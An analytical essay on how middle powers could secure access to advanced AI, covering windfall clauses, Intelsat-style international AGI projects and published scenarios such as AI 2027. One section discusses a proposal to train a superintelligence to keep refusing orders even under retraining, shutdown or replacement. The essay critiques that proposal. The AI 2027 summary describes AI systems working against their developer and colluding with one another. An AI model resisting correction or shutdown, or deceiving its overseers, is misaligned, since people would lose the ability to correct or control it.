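Other developers have promised less. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) notes that Google DeepMind's mission is to ensure that AI benefits everyone. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors can weigh humanity's long-term benefit against shareholders' interests, but they don't have to give any profits away. When the paper was written, OpenAI was the only company in the AI supply chain whose structure required it to pass on profits above a threshold.

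A *windfall clause* would create such a duty by contract. O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, propose that AI companies promise in advance to donate part of any extremely large profits. The donation would work like an income tax, with brackets based on the company's profits as a share of world output:

| Part of the company's profits, as a share of world output | Share of that part donated |
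|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

If world output were $268 trillion and a company made $5 trillion in profit, it would owe 1 percent of about $2.4 trillion of that profit and 20 percent of about $2.3 trillion. The total would be $488 billion, or nearly a tenth of its profit.

Signing a pledge to share very large AI profits costs a company little while those profits seem unlikely. For a company with a 1 percent chance of earning them by 2060, O'Keefe and colleagues put the expected cost in 2019 at about $650 million. With a 20 percent chance, it would be about $13 billion, and more if the profits came sooner. Companies now close to the frontier therefore have more reason to refuse to sign than they did in 2019.

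The clause has an advantage over taxes for people outside the US, because a company can agree to spend the money abroad without winning over American voters. But O'Keefe and colleagues worry that companies might use accounting tricks or simply refuse to pay. They also suggest that the clause could excuse a company from paying if its combined taxes and donations got too high. In that case, a large American tax on AI profits could reduce what foreigners received.

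### What governments have promised

The American and Chinese governments have made much vaguer promises. Neither Pax Silica nor the American AI export programme guarantees allies access to the best models, and China's statements about equal rights to AI don't commit it to supplying any. American financing has sometimes been very small. Dennis and colleagues report that the US export bank approved nearly $8 million between January 2020 and September 2023 to help other countries buy American AI.

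The record on older promises of foreign aid is not encouraging either. The UN has long had a target for rich countries to give 0.7 percent of national income, but only five of 31 exceeded it in 2023.

| Promise | Who is bound | Who could enforce it | Could the home government override it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter and principles | OpenAI | Its board and, to some extent, the attorneys general of California and Delaware | Yes, by restricting models |
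| The OpenAI Foundation's shares | OpenAI, as with any shareholder | The Foundation, in US courts | Yes, by taxing or blocking payments abroad |
| Anthropic's public benefit status | Anthropic's directors | Its shareholders, under Delaware law | Yes, as it did with Fable 5 |
| A windfall clause | Companies that sign | Whoever the contract names, in court | Yes, by taxing or blocking payments abroad |
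| American AI exports and Pax Silica | The US, politically | No outside body | It is the home government's own promise |
| China's AI initiatives | China, politically | No outside body | It is the home government's own promise |

Much of the research on sharing AI's benefits also focuses on poorer countries. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone in the world has a moral claim to benefit materially from advanced technology. They give five arguments, including human rights and the long shared history of human knowledge. They accept that the human-rights argument no longer applies once people's basic needs are met, so it would give Germany or Japan little claim to a share. The argument from shared knowledge seems to cover rich countries better, since their scientists and writers also contributed to that knowledge. However, a moral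 claim doesn't give a country any way to enforce it.

### Making a promise costly to break

A promise is more credible if breaking it is impossible or very expensive. Several devices could help, and they protect against different things.

Forethought suggests that middle powers could invest billions or even trillions of dollars in AI companies in return for guaranteed access to their technology. Microsoft probably has the best existing deal of this kind. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Microsoft would own 27 percent of OpenAI and keep access to its technology, including any AGI, until 2032. Such a deal would help if a company wanted to break its promise, because the investor could sue. It would help much less against the US government, which could ban exports or freeze the shares.

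The United Arab Emirates has accepted a similar risk. In its AI agreement with Washington, it promised to fund data centres in the US at least as large and powerful as those it gets at home (IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center for Stargate UAE* (2025)). American companies have a reason to keep the UAE happy while it is still paying, but they will have less reason once the data centres are finished, because those are on American soil.

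**Data centres and model copies abroad.** OpenAI offers to help other countries build data centres "in coordination with the US government". It said in *Introducing Stargate UK* that it would explore using up to 8,000 advanced chips in Britain in early 2026, and perhaps 31,000 later, partly for public services and national security. That could let Britain keep its data at home, but an order like the one in June 2026 could still cut off its access to the models.

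An ally would be safer with a copy of the model that it controlled. In the earlier example, suppose the US gave its allies chips and model copies worth 5 before they helped. They would have a net gain of 1 even if the US broke the rest of its promise, so they could help without trusting it. Fearon describes a similar remedy, in which a rising state transfers some of the sources of its new strength to others.

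Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give a historical example of sharing that was hard to undo. In 1959 a Volvo engineer invented the modern seat belt, and the company let other carmakers use the design for free. Once they knew how to make it, Volvo could not take that knowledge back. A copy of an AI model given to an ally would lose its value sooner than the seat belt design, and American officials would worry that China might steal the model from the ally's data centre.

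A treaty or a law passed by Congress would avoid one of the problems with the Quebec Agreement, because lawmakers would know what the country had promised. The 1958 agreement rests on an Act of Congress and has lasted 68 years, although the US has benefited from it throughout. But Congress can override a treaty with a later law, and presidents have withdrawn from treaties on their own authority, as George W. Bush did from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Dennis and colleagues point out that international commitments often lack the courts and enforcement that domestic ones have.

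**Kill switches.** Forethought also discusses giving allies kill switches that could destroy American data centres if the US withdrew access to AI, an idea it credits to the AI Futures Project. The allies would keep supplying chips in exchange for access, and the switches would give the US a reason to keep the deal once it no longer needed the chips. In the earlier example, if the switches could do 30 of damage, the US would keep its promise as long as it thought the chance of the allies using them successfully was more than one in six.

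The US would have to agree to this while it still needed its allies, and it might later remove the switches. If removing them cost less than 5, it would do so and then break its promise. A very capable AI might find a cheap way to remove them, or the US could build new data centres without them. Hackers or a hostile state might also trigger the switches. An ally that used them could expect severe retaliation. A temporary shutdown would be a more believable threat than destruction. Dennis and colleagues mention research on controls built into AI chips, which might make temporary shutdowns possible, but the technology needs much more work.

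### Superintelligence that refuses to disempower other states

Forethought's most ambitious proposal is for the US to train its superintelligence to refuse to attack middle powers or interfere with their sovereignty. It could also train the system to keep sharing AI with them. The argument is that the US could still become as rich and secure as it liked, and would lose only the ability to conquer or coerce countries it probably doesn't want to conquer anyway. In return, those countries would cooperate with it and have no reason to attack its data centres.

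AI companies already train models to refuse some requests, but those refusals do not bind the company, because it can retrain the model. To bind the US government, an AI system would have to keep refusing even if the government tried to retrain it, switch it off, replace it or bomb its data centres. Forethought accepts that this would mean permanently handing military and political power to AI, and that many people would consider it insane.

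The handover would also make mistakes permanent, because nobody could correct the system if it turned out to have harmful goals or misunderstood what "interfering with sovereignty" meant. It might, for example, block legitimate sanctions against a country developing biological weapons. The handover would only be safe if people had already learned to build superintelligence that reliably did what they intended.

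Other countries would find such a promise very hard to check. Inspectors could study how the US trained the model, but they would also need to know that no group of people and other AI systems could ever overpower the model. Forethought compares this to predicting who would win a civil war. Even ordinary safeguards are hard to verify, as Amazon's researchers showed by getting around those on Fable 5.

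AI could make smaller commitments easier. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) suggests that AI agents could carry out agreements with complicated conditions, such as one to release a new model to Japan whenever Japan delivers a shipment of equipment. It also warns that the ability to make credible commitments is "dual-use". A state that could use AI to guarantee its promises could also guarantee its threats.

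A temporary version would be less drastic. The US could build a system that, for two years, refused to help coerce US allies, after which people would regain full control. This might protect the allies through a short intelligence explosion, while the US still needed their chipmaking equipment, but it would not protect them afterwards.

Forethought expects any real handover to be gradual, and wants middle powers to start pressing for parts of it now. They could ask the US government to publish the rules that govern its most powerful AI systems, and to design military AI to obey international law. A later administration could change those rules, but if it had to publish the change, allies would get some warning.

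## Proposals to give allies a say in a US-led AGI project

Advance warning of a rule change lets an ally prepare, but to prevent the change, the ally would need some power over the decision. Several writers have therefore proposed that allies become members of a US-led project to build AGI. Their proposals differ mainly in what an ally could block.

### What different kinds of participation would prevent

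| Form of participation | What the ally gets | What it could prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | A chance to object before the US decides | Surprises, but not the decision itself |
| Observers and inspectors | A view of training runs, safety tests or data centres | Secret violations, if exposure would embarrass or deter the US |
| Shared security duties | Custody of something the project needs, such as a data centre or part of a model | Use of that part without its consent |
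| Weighted votes | Votes in proportion to its contribution | Decisions that need a large majority, if enough other members agree |
| Veto | The right to refuse alone | Any decision the veto covers, as long as the US obeys the rules |

NATO's Nuclear Planning Group, created in 1966, is a well-developed form of consultation. Ministers from every member except France discuss nuclear policy there and decide by consensus. NATO says its forces would fly a nuclear mission only if the group approved and the American president and British prime minister authorised it. Germany could also refuse to let its pilots carry American bombs. But the president can launch missiles from American submarines and silos without the group's consent. In 1978 President Carter put off production of the neutron bomb, a warhead meant largely for Europe, soon after the West German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, took political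 risks at home to support it.

The F-35 fighter programme shows what allies can get by contributing money and parts. Eight countries helped the US develop the aircraft. Britain put in about $2 billion, more than any other ally, and British companies make roughly 15 percent of each aircraft by value. Even so, Britain had to threaten to pull out in 2006 before it got satisfactory assurances that it could operate and upgrade its aircraft independently.

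The US removed Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying Russian air-defence missiles, even though Turkey had invested more than $1 billion and its companies made over 900 parts. Replacing the Turkish suppliers took about three years and cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but this did not prevent the removal.

### How Intelsat worked

Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) describes a more encouraging precedent, the international consortium that built the first global network of communications satellites. The US had the technology and money to build a network alone, and its allies put no serious pressure on it to share. It chose to share because President Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race and influence in developing countries. Without Intelsat, the network would probably have belonged to the telephone company AT&T and served mainly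 rich countries.

In August 1962 Congress created a private company, COMSAT, to set up the satellite system with other countries. Two years later the US, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European states signed an interim agreement. The members owned the satellites jointly, COMSAT managed them, and other companies built them under contract. The first satellite went up in April 1965, and the network covered every inhabited continent by 1969.

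Each member's votes matched its share of the costs. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) gives the US 61 percent, Britain 8.4, France and West Germany 6.1 each, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17 percent between them, and every founder's share would shrink in proportion to make room. The American share could therefore not fall below about 50.6 percent (61 × 0.83).

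The allies got satellite service, a return on their investment and, if their companies were competitive, some of the contracts. They could also use inventions from the project for free in the joint system. But the agreement excluded technical information about rockets, which could carry nuclear warheads as well as satellites. When France and West Germany built a satellite, Symphonie, they needed an American rocket to launch it, and the US agreed to provide one only if they did not use the satellite commercially. Europe then developed its own rocket, Ariane, which first flew in 1979.

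### When the US could be outvoted

In 1964, the US could win an ordinary vote on Intelsat's governing committee alone. But budgets were among fourteen matters that required 12.5 points on top of the American share of 61, or 73.5 in total. Even with the support of Canada, Australia and Japan, the US had only 69.5, so a united Europe could block a budget.

The US had insisted on bringing Canada, Australia and Japan into the negotiations as a counterweight to Europe. If the committee had still not agreed after 60 days, the threshold for budgets and a few other matters fell to 69.5 points, exactly what the US and those three countries had together. The allies could never pass anything against the US, because they had only 39 points between them.

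The permanent INTELSAT agreement, which took effect in 1973, capped any member's votes at 40 percent, according to the text in the United Nations Treaty Series' *Agreement relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization "INTELSAT"* (1981). A substantive decision passed if at least four governors with two-thirds of the votes supported it, or if all but three governors did, however many votes they held. On a board of 20, the US and two supporters could lose to the other 17, so the US needed at least three other governors to block a decision. A paper from the Belgian Chamber of Representatives lists the end of the American veto among the main changes.

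When Intelsat, the international satellite consortium, was founded, the US accepted that it would probably lose influence later because it wanted a quick agreement and control over the early decisions. Both sides also expected the US's technological lead to shrink, which would give the Europeans a stronger bargaining position within a few years. With an AGI project, the American lead might grow instead. Allies that had accepted weak votes at first in return for a promise to renegotiate would then be bargaining when the US needed them least, and Forethought acknowledges that the US might be less willing to give up influence at that point.

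### An Intelsat for AGI

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) makes a detailed proposal based on the precedent, though it says the specifics are almost certainly wrong. The founders would be the US, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. France and India could join later by buying shares. Taiwan would be left out of the founding group because this might make China more willing to join. Members would need the project's permission to train the largest models. The project would hire one or more companies, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, to build AGI.

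The US would hold 52 percent of the shares, and the other eight founders would hold 15 percent between them. Another 10 percent would go to all countries in good standing, meaning those that do not attack members or train frontier models without permission. Other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23 percent. Forethought expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. The eight allied founders would pay $150 billion of that, much less than the roughly $500 billion Leicht thinks they would need to build a frontier model themselves.

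The US could win ordinary votes alone, and nothing could pass without it, because everyone else together would have at most 48 percent of the votes. Major decisions, such as releasing a model or setting the principles it must follow, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The US would need the support of at least five of its eight founding partners, so any four of them could block a major decision.

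Without the requirement that two-thirds of the founders also agree, the US might be able to pass major decisions alone. Companies would get no votes, so if they bought the whole 23 percent and only countries' shares counted, the US would have 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5 percent, just over the two-thirds needed. The draft treaty attached to the proposal omits the founders' rule, so an ally that signed it as written might be unable to block anything.

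Forethought also proposes some physical protection for the allies. Half the project's computing power would be outside the US, and every founder would have access to kill switches. Each of the nine founders would hold part of the encrypted model, and unlocking it would take six of them. The encryption would protect a stored model better than one in use, since a model has to be unlocked to run, and half the computers would be in the US.

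### Other designs

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the US government would take charge of AGI development by 2027 or 2028. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness*, recommends bringing in Britain, Japan, South Korea and other democratic allies. He models this alliance on the Quebec Agreement and its rule of mutual consent. A wider group of countries would get peaceful benefits and a promise that the alliance would not attack them with superintelligence. In return, they would not build superintelligence themselves.

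Aschenbrenner wants the data centres to be in the US and proposes no voting rules, so allies would have fewer safeguards under his plan than under Forethought's. He also models his plan on the agreement that Britain lost after the war. In *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, he proposes offering China a deal too, but only once the US is clearly going to win. Dubach (2026) notes in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts* that by 21 May 2026 the leading laboratories had not merged and no coordinated democratic coalition had appeared, though the period Aschenbrenner predicted has not ended.

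Haydn Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes that the US and its allies carry out frontier training runs through a public-private partnership. An international agency would check each country's AI regulation, and countries without certified regulation could not import advanced chips. Allies would have a place in the project but would also have reason to fear losing their certification.

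A joint laboratory could instead follow CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva that twelve European countries founded in 1954. Each member has one vote on its council, and CERN publishes its results and does no military research. Equal votes would give a middle power far more influence than it had in Intelsat, but the US would be unlikely to accept them. In 1962 the US kept the satellite negotiations out of the United Nations partly because it expected developing countries to demand one vote each. CERN also spends only about $1.5 billion a year. Publishing the design of a superintelligence would be much riskier than publishing particle measurements.

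A more drastic option is a single international project with the exclusive right to develop advanced AI. Katzke and Futerman cite a 2023 proposal by Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis for such a project, called the Multinational AGI Consortium. It would stop the race if every capable country joined and inspectors could detect cheating. It would have to include China, so it would depend on the same kind of verification as an agreement to halt superintelligence.

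Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) finds the overall effect of centralising development very unclear, but tentatively guesses that a single project would be worse than several because it would concentrate power. Forethought's 2026 proposal tentatively favours an international project, partly because several governments would share control. The two papers are hard to reconcile unless the allies' votes really restrain the US.

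Interest in such projects has continued. In November 2025 a group of 29 authors, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, published *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025), a memo on how several countries could develop advanced AI together. But Forethought says in *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) that it does not currently plan to continue most of its own work on the subject.

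No government appears to have endorsed a US-led AGI project in which allies would vote. In 2024, an official commission that advises the US Congress recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, according to Katzke and Futerman, but the programme would be American. In 2025, the European Commission compared its plan for very large AI data centres to CERN. Those data centres would give European researchers more computing power but no say over American models.

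### Objections and replies

American officials would worry that allies might leak the project's secrets. Klaus Fuchs, who came to the atomic bomb project with the British mission, passed its designs to the Soviet Union, but so did Theodore Hall, an American. Five of the nine founding members in Forethought's proposal already share intelligence through the Five Eyes alliance, and the project could give full technical access only to a small group. Restricting access would reduce the risk but leave some members voting on systems they could not examine.

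Giving allies a vote would slow decisions. Intelsat's 60-day waiting period was harmless for satellites, but if AI made research five times as fast, a 60-day wait would delay about ten months' worth of progress at the old pace. Forethought would limit votes to a few major decisions. It also argues that a project with everyone's resources would have a larger lead and could pause without losing it. That makes sense if the project includes all the serious competitors, but much less sense if China is outside it and close behind.

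Private companies are a bigger obstacle than they were in the 1960s, when the US government had developed much of the early satellite technology and controlled every American rocket. Companies now own the leading AI models and most of the chips. Forethought suggests attracting them with contracts and training runs three to ten times larger than they could otherwise afford. Another approach would leave AGI with private companies but encourage governments and people around the world to buy shares in them. That would be easier to arrange, but shareholders could not have overruled the June 2026 export order.

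Most of the world would have little or no say in any of these American-led projects. Forethought concedes that its list of founders is unrepresentative and unjust, but defends it as perhaps the only feasible alternative to control by one country. India, with about 18 percent of the world's population, would get roughly 0.9 percent of the shares for free. A UN-led project would be more legitimate, but Forethought thinks it would be less feasible and could stall in the Security Council.

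A single project could also concentrate power within the United States. Katzke and Futerman argue that a system able to dominate foreign states would give whoever controlled it unprecedented power at home, and that racing to build it would require secrecy. Forethought replies that member governments would insist on checks because each would fear the others. These checks would protect Americans too, but only if members could see what the project was doing and could stop it.

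Allies could also buy frontier AI from only one seller, with no competition to hold down prices. The eight allied founders would together get back only 15 percent of the profits.

The hardest thing to explain is why the US would agree. Forethought lists benefits such as shared costs, foreign researchers and priority access to scarce chips. It also lists threats allies could make, including withholding lithography machines, banning their citizens from working on American AI projects and closing their markets. Because the US would give up so little control, these threats may not need to be very credible, but allies also have reason to doubt that their votes would be worth much.

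The US might also join and later leave. The 1964 Intelsat agreement let any member withdraw on three months' notice. If an AGI treaty had the same clause, the US could wait until the project succeeded, give notice and take over the data centres on its own soil. The allies would then have to decide within three months whether to use their kill switches.

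## What published AGI scenarios say happens to other states

*AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is the best-known published AGI scenario, a detailed story of how the next few years might go. In one ending, American and Chinese diplomats discuss an "Intelsat for AGI", but their governments do not act on it.

Writing a scenario tests whether a set of assumptions fits together. An author who has to decide what Britain does in May 2027 may notice that Britain has no right to see the most important AI model. But a consistent story isn't evidence that events will follow it. Adding detail makes a story more vivid but lowers the chance that all of it will happen. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80 percent chance of happening once the earlier ones have, the chance that all ten happen is only about 11 percent.

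### AI 2027

The web edition of *AI 2027* gives predictive accuracy as its goal and draws on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. At publication, its authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though their median dates were somewhat later.

In "AI 2027", a fictional American company called OpenBrain automates its own AI research. A Chinese rival steals one of its models and stays a few months behind. By August 2027, American companies have 70 percent of the world's AI compute and China has 10 percent. The remaining share, about 20 percent, is twice China's, but no other country has a significant AI project.

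In *AI 2027*, America's allies know very little about the AI being developed at OpenBrain, a fictional US company. OpenBrain has promised to show its models to Britain's AI Security Institute before deployment, but it counts only release outside the company as deployment, so Britain never sees the models OpenBrain uses internally. In August 2027 the US gives its closest intelligence allies limited access to a model called Agent-3, to build goodwill in case of a conflict. A month later, OpenBrain has a much better model, Agent-4.

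In *AI 2027*, a leak in October reveals that an AI system called Agent-4 may be working against OpenBrain, the company that built it. European leaders hold summits to demand a pause, and India, Israel, Russia and China join them. But a committee of OpenBrain executives and US officials makes the decision, and the scenario has two endings, depending on how the committee votes.

In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. American and Chinese AIs later negotiate a peace that secretly serves their own goals. People everywhere briefly enjoy cures for most diseases and a luxurious basic income before the AI kills nearly all of them with biological weapons in 2030.

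In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way, and OpenBrain builds an AI that obeys the committee. Foreign aid and basic incomes end poverty in developing countries. By 2030 countries are joining a world government "under United Nations branding but obvious US control". Their citizens would be rich, but their governments would be vassals or close to it, entirely dependent on the committee's generosity because nobody outside the US could compel it to share.

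Kokotajlo and colleagues mention an independent AI effort in only one sentence, in which some European leaders call for one but their capabilities "continue to be insufficient". Abecassis and colleagues are more optimistic, arguing that pooled computing power would probably be enough to produce frontier models in the next few years. They also report that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the US and China, though some of these have moved to American companies and would have to be persuaded to return. They accept that keeping up with the frontier would probably take far more investment. In *AI 2027*, where OpenBrain eventually makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, keeping up would be much harder than catching up once.

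Allies did somewhat better in the real 2026 than in the story, because Anthropic offered Mythos Preview to some of their organisations when the public had no access to it. But the loophole in Britain's agreement is realistic, and the EU's AI Act probably has a similar one.

### Later scenarios from the same group

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) changes some of the assumptions in the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. In the newer scenario, OpenBrain has two American competitors only a month behind it. A foreign customer could then choose among three sellers, but the US government could still stop all three from selling abroad with a single export order.

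The group's *AI 2040: Plan A*, from July 2026, recommends a deal between all major powers, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The US and China would carry out a "verified slowdown", and several companies in several countries would advance slowly. Companies would be open about everything except the models themselves. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* reports that, under the plan, superintelligence would arrive in 2040, after a decade spent on safety and on spreading the technology's power widely.

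The AI 2040 plan would be much better for middle powers than either ending of *AI 2027*. In *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, an online discussion, a defender of the plan stresses that more companies in more countries would have frontier AI. But the plan depends on an agreement between Washington and Beijing. A contributor to another discussion, *AI 2040 Plan A*, says the plan's writers expect the treaty to fall apart eventually. Middle powers would then be back in a race, though perhaps with frontier companies of their own.

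### Europe 2031

*Europe 2031* centres on a middle power's problem. Juijn, van Baarsen and colleagues published it on 11 June 2026, one day before the US cut foreigners off from Fable 5, and describe it as "disciplined imagination, not a prediction".

The *Europe 2031* scenario describes a Europe that misjudges how fast AI will move, how much AI will change, and its own ability to catch up. By March 2031, six people in Washington are deciding the continent's future. Schaefer (2026), in *Europe's doomsday AI scenario comes alive*, describes the ultimatum they are considering, in which the US vice president tells the leaders of the Netherlands, France and Germany to hand over control of ASML or lose access to American computing power. A critical essay, *Europe 2031 is a bet not a forecast*, sums up Europe's remaining options as becoming an American protectorate, turning to China, or fading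 into irrelevance.

The ultimatum makes sense only if the US still wants something Europe has, so Europe has some leverage. It loses because a computing cut-off would hurt it almost immediately, while chipmakers could keep using the lithography machines they already own, at least for a while. The story would be less convincing if European companies could switch to other computers, or if a Dutch threat to withdraw ASML's engineers could quickly stop American chip production.

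*Europe 2031* assumes that Europe can't manage without the best American AI, which Caffarra disputes. The scenario recommends accepting "ugly trade-offs" and building leverage instead of relying entirely on moonshots, according to Science|Business' *Europe 2031 scenario offers stark message about consequences of European inaction*.

### RAND's eight futures

Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) wrote eight short scenarios for RAND in *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. They interviewed 26 experts and chose scenarios for their impact rather than their probability. In four scenarios several actors are developing AGI, and in the other four one actor leads. Each group includes a scenario in which AGI strengthens the US, one in which it strengthens US adversaries, one in which it weakens both, and one in which development stops before AGI arrives.

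The US gains the advantage in two of the scenarios, but its allies fare very differently in each. In "Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads", companies in the US, Europe, China and Japan all build AGI. The US and its allies restrict China's access to chips, and American and European regulators agree on common rules. Allies become richer and more powerful because the US can't control the chip supply chain without them.

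In "The New '90s", the US government takes direct control of AI development. Other countries are more than a year behind in building AGI and several years behind in using it. The US decides who gets access and how to share the benefits.

One difference in "The New '90s" is that AI helps attackers more than defenders, which gives the US a reason to keep the technology within its borders. The other is that the US has become far less reliant on the rest of the world. Pavel and colleagues assume this second change, which would take years if replacing allied chipmaking equipment is as slow as it now appears.

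One scenario, "Authoritarian Advantage", describes a Chinese lead. China offers surveillance technology, infrastructure and shared computing power to countries in Latin America, Africa and the Middle East. The US turns protectionist, which damages its relations with allies whose economies are closely tied to China's. In "Cold War 2" neither side wins, and both try to lock other countries into their own AI.

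Other states have even smaller parts in most of the remaining scenarios. In "Mushroom Cloud Computing", China might seize Taiwan to stop the US from pulling ahead. In "The Corked Bottle", countries sign a treaty to limit AGI after a serious accident, but the US and China both evade it. In "The AGI Coup", AI systems take power from everyone.

### Bargaining among nuclear states

*Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity*, an online essay, is unusual because its author gives probabilities. The author thinks the leading project will try for domination by one country with a chance of two-thirds, and for a balance among several countries with a chance of one-third. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is a quarter in the first case and three-quarters in the second:

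- domination by one country: 2/3 × 1/4 = 17 percent
- a lasting balance: 1/3 × 3/4 = 25 percent
- human extinction or disempowerment: the remaining 58 percent.

One person's guesses put the odds at 60 percent for a balance and 40 percent for domination if humanity avoids catastrophe. Domination could therefore be the less likely result even if it is the more popular goal.

A balance of power would not necessarily help Japan or Germany, because only countries with nuclear weapons bargain in most of the essay's scenarios. In one scenario, the nuclear-armed countries build a joint superintelligence designed to satisfy all their governments. Britain, France and India would be included, while Japan, Germany, South Korea and Canada would depend on the goodwill of others. Only one scenario gives all people a roughly equal say, and it requires the winner to give up its power voluntarily.

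The essay leaves out leverage from chips, machines and markets. It also treats having nuclear weapons as enough for a state to be included, although a small force like Britain's might stop deterring a superintelligent opponent sooner than a large one would.

### When leads fade

*Advanced AI Possible Futures*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, includes a "Plateau" scenario in which nobody gets far ahead. A shortage of data slows progress in 2026, and American investment stalls. Europe builds on open-source models, and by 2027 the best opportunities are in smaller, cheaper systems that run locally and suit local languages. The scenario's timing has already proved wrong, since American investment has kept rising and models have kept improving quickly. A later plateau could still help Europe in the same way, but there is no sign of one yet.

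In *Plausible tomorrow 2*, a scenario from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, the outcome for the Netherlands is more mixed. A fictional Dutch company competes worldwide, but a boom in Chinese lithography has overshadowed ASML. The Netherlands keeps some influence by finding a new strength as its old one fades. In *Plausible tomorrow 3*, only the US and China have highly advanced AI, and the Netherlands depends entirely on one or both of them.

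Other states can also be in danger if the leading state loses its advantage. In RAND's "The Wild Frontier", AGI becomes cheap and easy to copy, so allied governments have AI as good as America's, but so do hostile states, criminals and political extremists. Middle powers would no longer need US permission to use AI, though they would need much better defences.

### Two frameworks for middle powers

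Winter-Levy, Phillips-Robins and Tawil of the Carnegie Endowment sort possible futures into four worlds, based on the speed of progress and the gap between the best AI and cheap alternatives. In the one they call "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large. American companies learn to prevent distillation, their lead over China grows, and the US restricts access to its best models. A middle power's best option in this world may be to control something the US needs.

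The other three worlds are "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage". Going by the names, Tiered Access combines a large gap with slow progress, so a country would want a place in the top tier. Transform or Die combines a small gap with fast progress, so everyone could get good AI and the countries that reorganised fastest would do best. Adopt for Advantage combines a small gap with slow progress. It would be the calmest world, and countries would benefit from adopting AI steadily. According to the Carnegie paper, chokepoints are valuable in almost every future, and the world may move from one of the four to another.

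The June 2026 restrictions fit Chokepoint World for organisations that needed the strongest cyber-defence tools. Most other users had good substitutes, so their situation was closer to Transform or Die. One country can therefore be in different scenarios in different industries at the same time.

*In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, 2025) bases its scenarios on what the US and China want. In the *securitized world*, both treat AI as a weapon and share it only with trusted partners. A middle power has to pick a patron, make itself indispensable and prove that it can keep secrets. In the *mercantilist world*, both treat AI more like oil. A middle power then needs something to sell to afford AI, and may be able to bargain with both sides. Leicht thinks this world might be the most stable.

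His third possibility is a *world of clashing doctrines*, in which the US guards its lead while China, unable to close the gap, spreads cheap or open models to win friends and customers. Middle powers must choose between expensive access to frontier models and cheaper Chinese AI, and those that choose the cheaper AI could suffer badly if frontier models later become essential.

This prediction was fairly accurate for 2026. The US restricted its best models, while China courted other countries with open models and a new AI organisation. But the US also promoted AI exports and soon lifted its restrictions. US pressure on Kazakhstan to choose a side matches another strategy Leicht describes, in which a great power uses access to AI to build exclusive alliances.

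The June reversal is also a reason to use both frameworks. A government that watched only the technology would have missed two changes in American policy in those eighteen days, because the gap between the best and second-best models barely changed.

### Bystanders by argument or by omission

The table compares the main scenarios.

| Scenario | Who leads | What other states do | What they receive | Deciding assumption |
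|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, race | US, then AI | Demand a pause | Brief wealth, then extinction | The US loses control of its AI |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown | US | Demand a pause, fail to catch up | Wealth under American control | The US keeps control and chooses to share |
| *AI 2040: Plan A* | US and China, under a deal | Join the deal, and some host frontier companies | Wider access to frontier AI | The US and China can verify a slowdown |
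| *Europe 2031* | US | Fail to find a strong position in AI | An ultimatum | Europe can be hurt faster than the US |
| RAND, coalition of democracies | US and allies | Build AGI and help control chips | More wealth and power | The US needs its allies |
| RAND, The New '90s | US | Fall years behind | Whatever the US offers | The US no longer needs them |
| RAND, Cold War 2 | US and China | Face pressure to adopt one side's AI | Investment and dependence | AGI stays expensive |
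| RAND, Authoritarian Advantage | China | Many accept Chinese technology | Infrastructure and surveillance tools | AGI favours authoritarian rule |
| RAND, The Wild Frontier | Nobody | Build or copy AGI | Powerful AI and many new threats | AGI becomes cheap |
| *Geopolitical Singularity*, domination | One nuclear state | Other nuclear states may win token concessions | Whatever the winner allows | One state gets a decisive advantage |
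| *Geopolitical Singularity*, balance | Several nuclear states | Only nuclear states bargain, in most versions | A say for nuclear states | Nobody keeps a decisive advantage |
| CFG, Plateau | Nobody for long | Build on open models | Useful local AI | Progress stalls |

Middle powers clearly change the outcome in only a few of these scenarios, mainly Plateau and the one in which democracies form a coalition. In most of the rest, they protest, depend on others or wait.

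This is partly because Pavel and colleagues wrote for American policymakers and measured success by American power. They mention an outcome in which the US and its adversaries both gain power relative to the rest of the world, which middle powers might fear most. They give it no scenario of its own because such gains usually favour one side. That is a good reason for American policymakers to skip it, but not for readers in middle powers such as Japan.

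Europe also does badly in *Europe 2031*, which Europeans wrote for Europeans, so the choice of reader can't fully explain why other states do badly in these scenarios. Countries without frontier AI will arguably have little influence if progress is fast enough. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has an AI that outperforms human programmers in March 2027 and one that outperforms every human AI researcher in September. A Dutch export ban on new lithography machines in March would do very little by September, because OpenBrain's chips would already be running.

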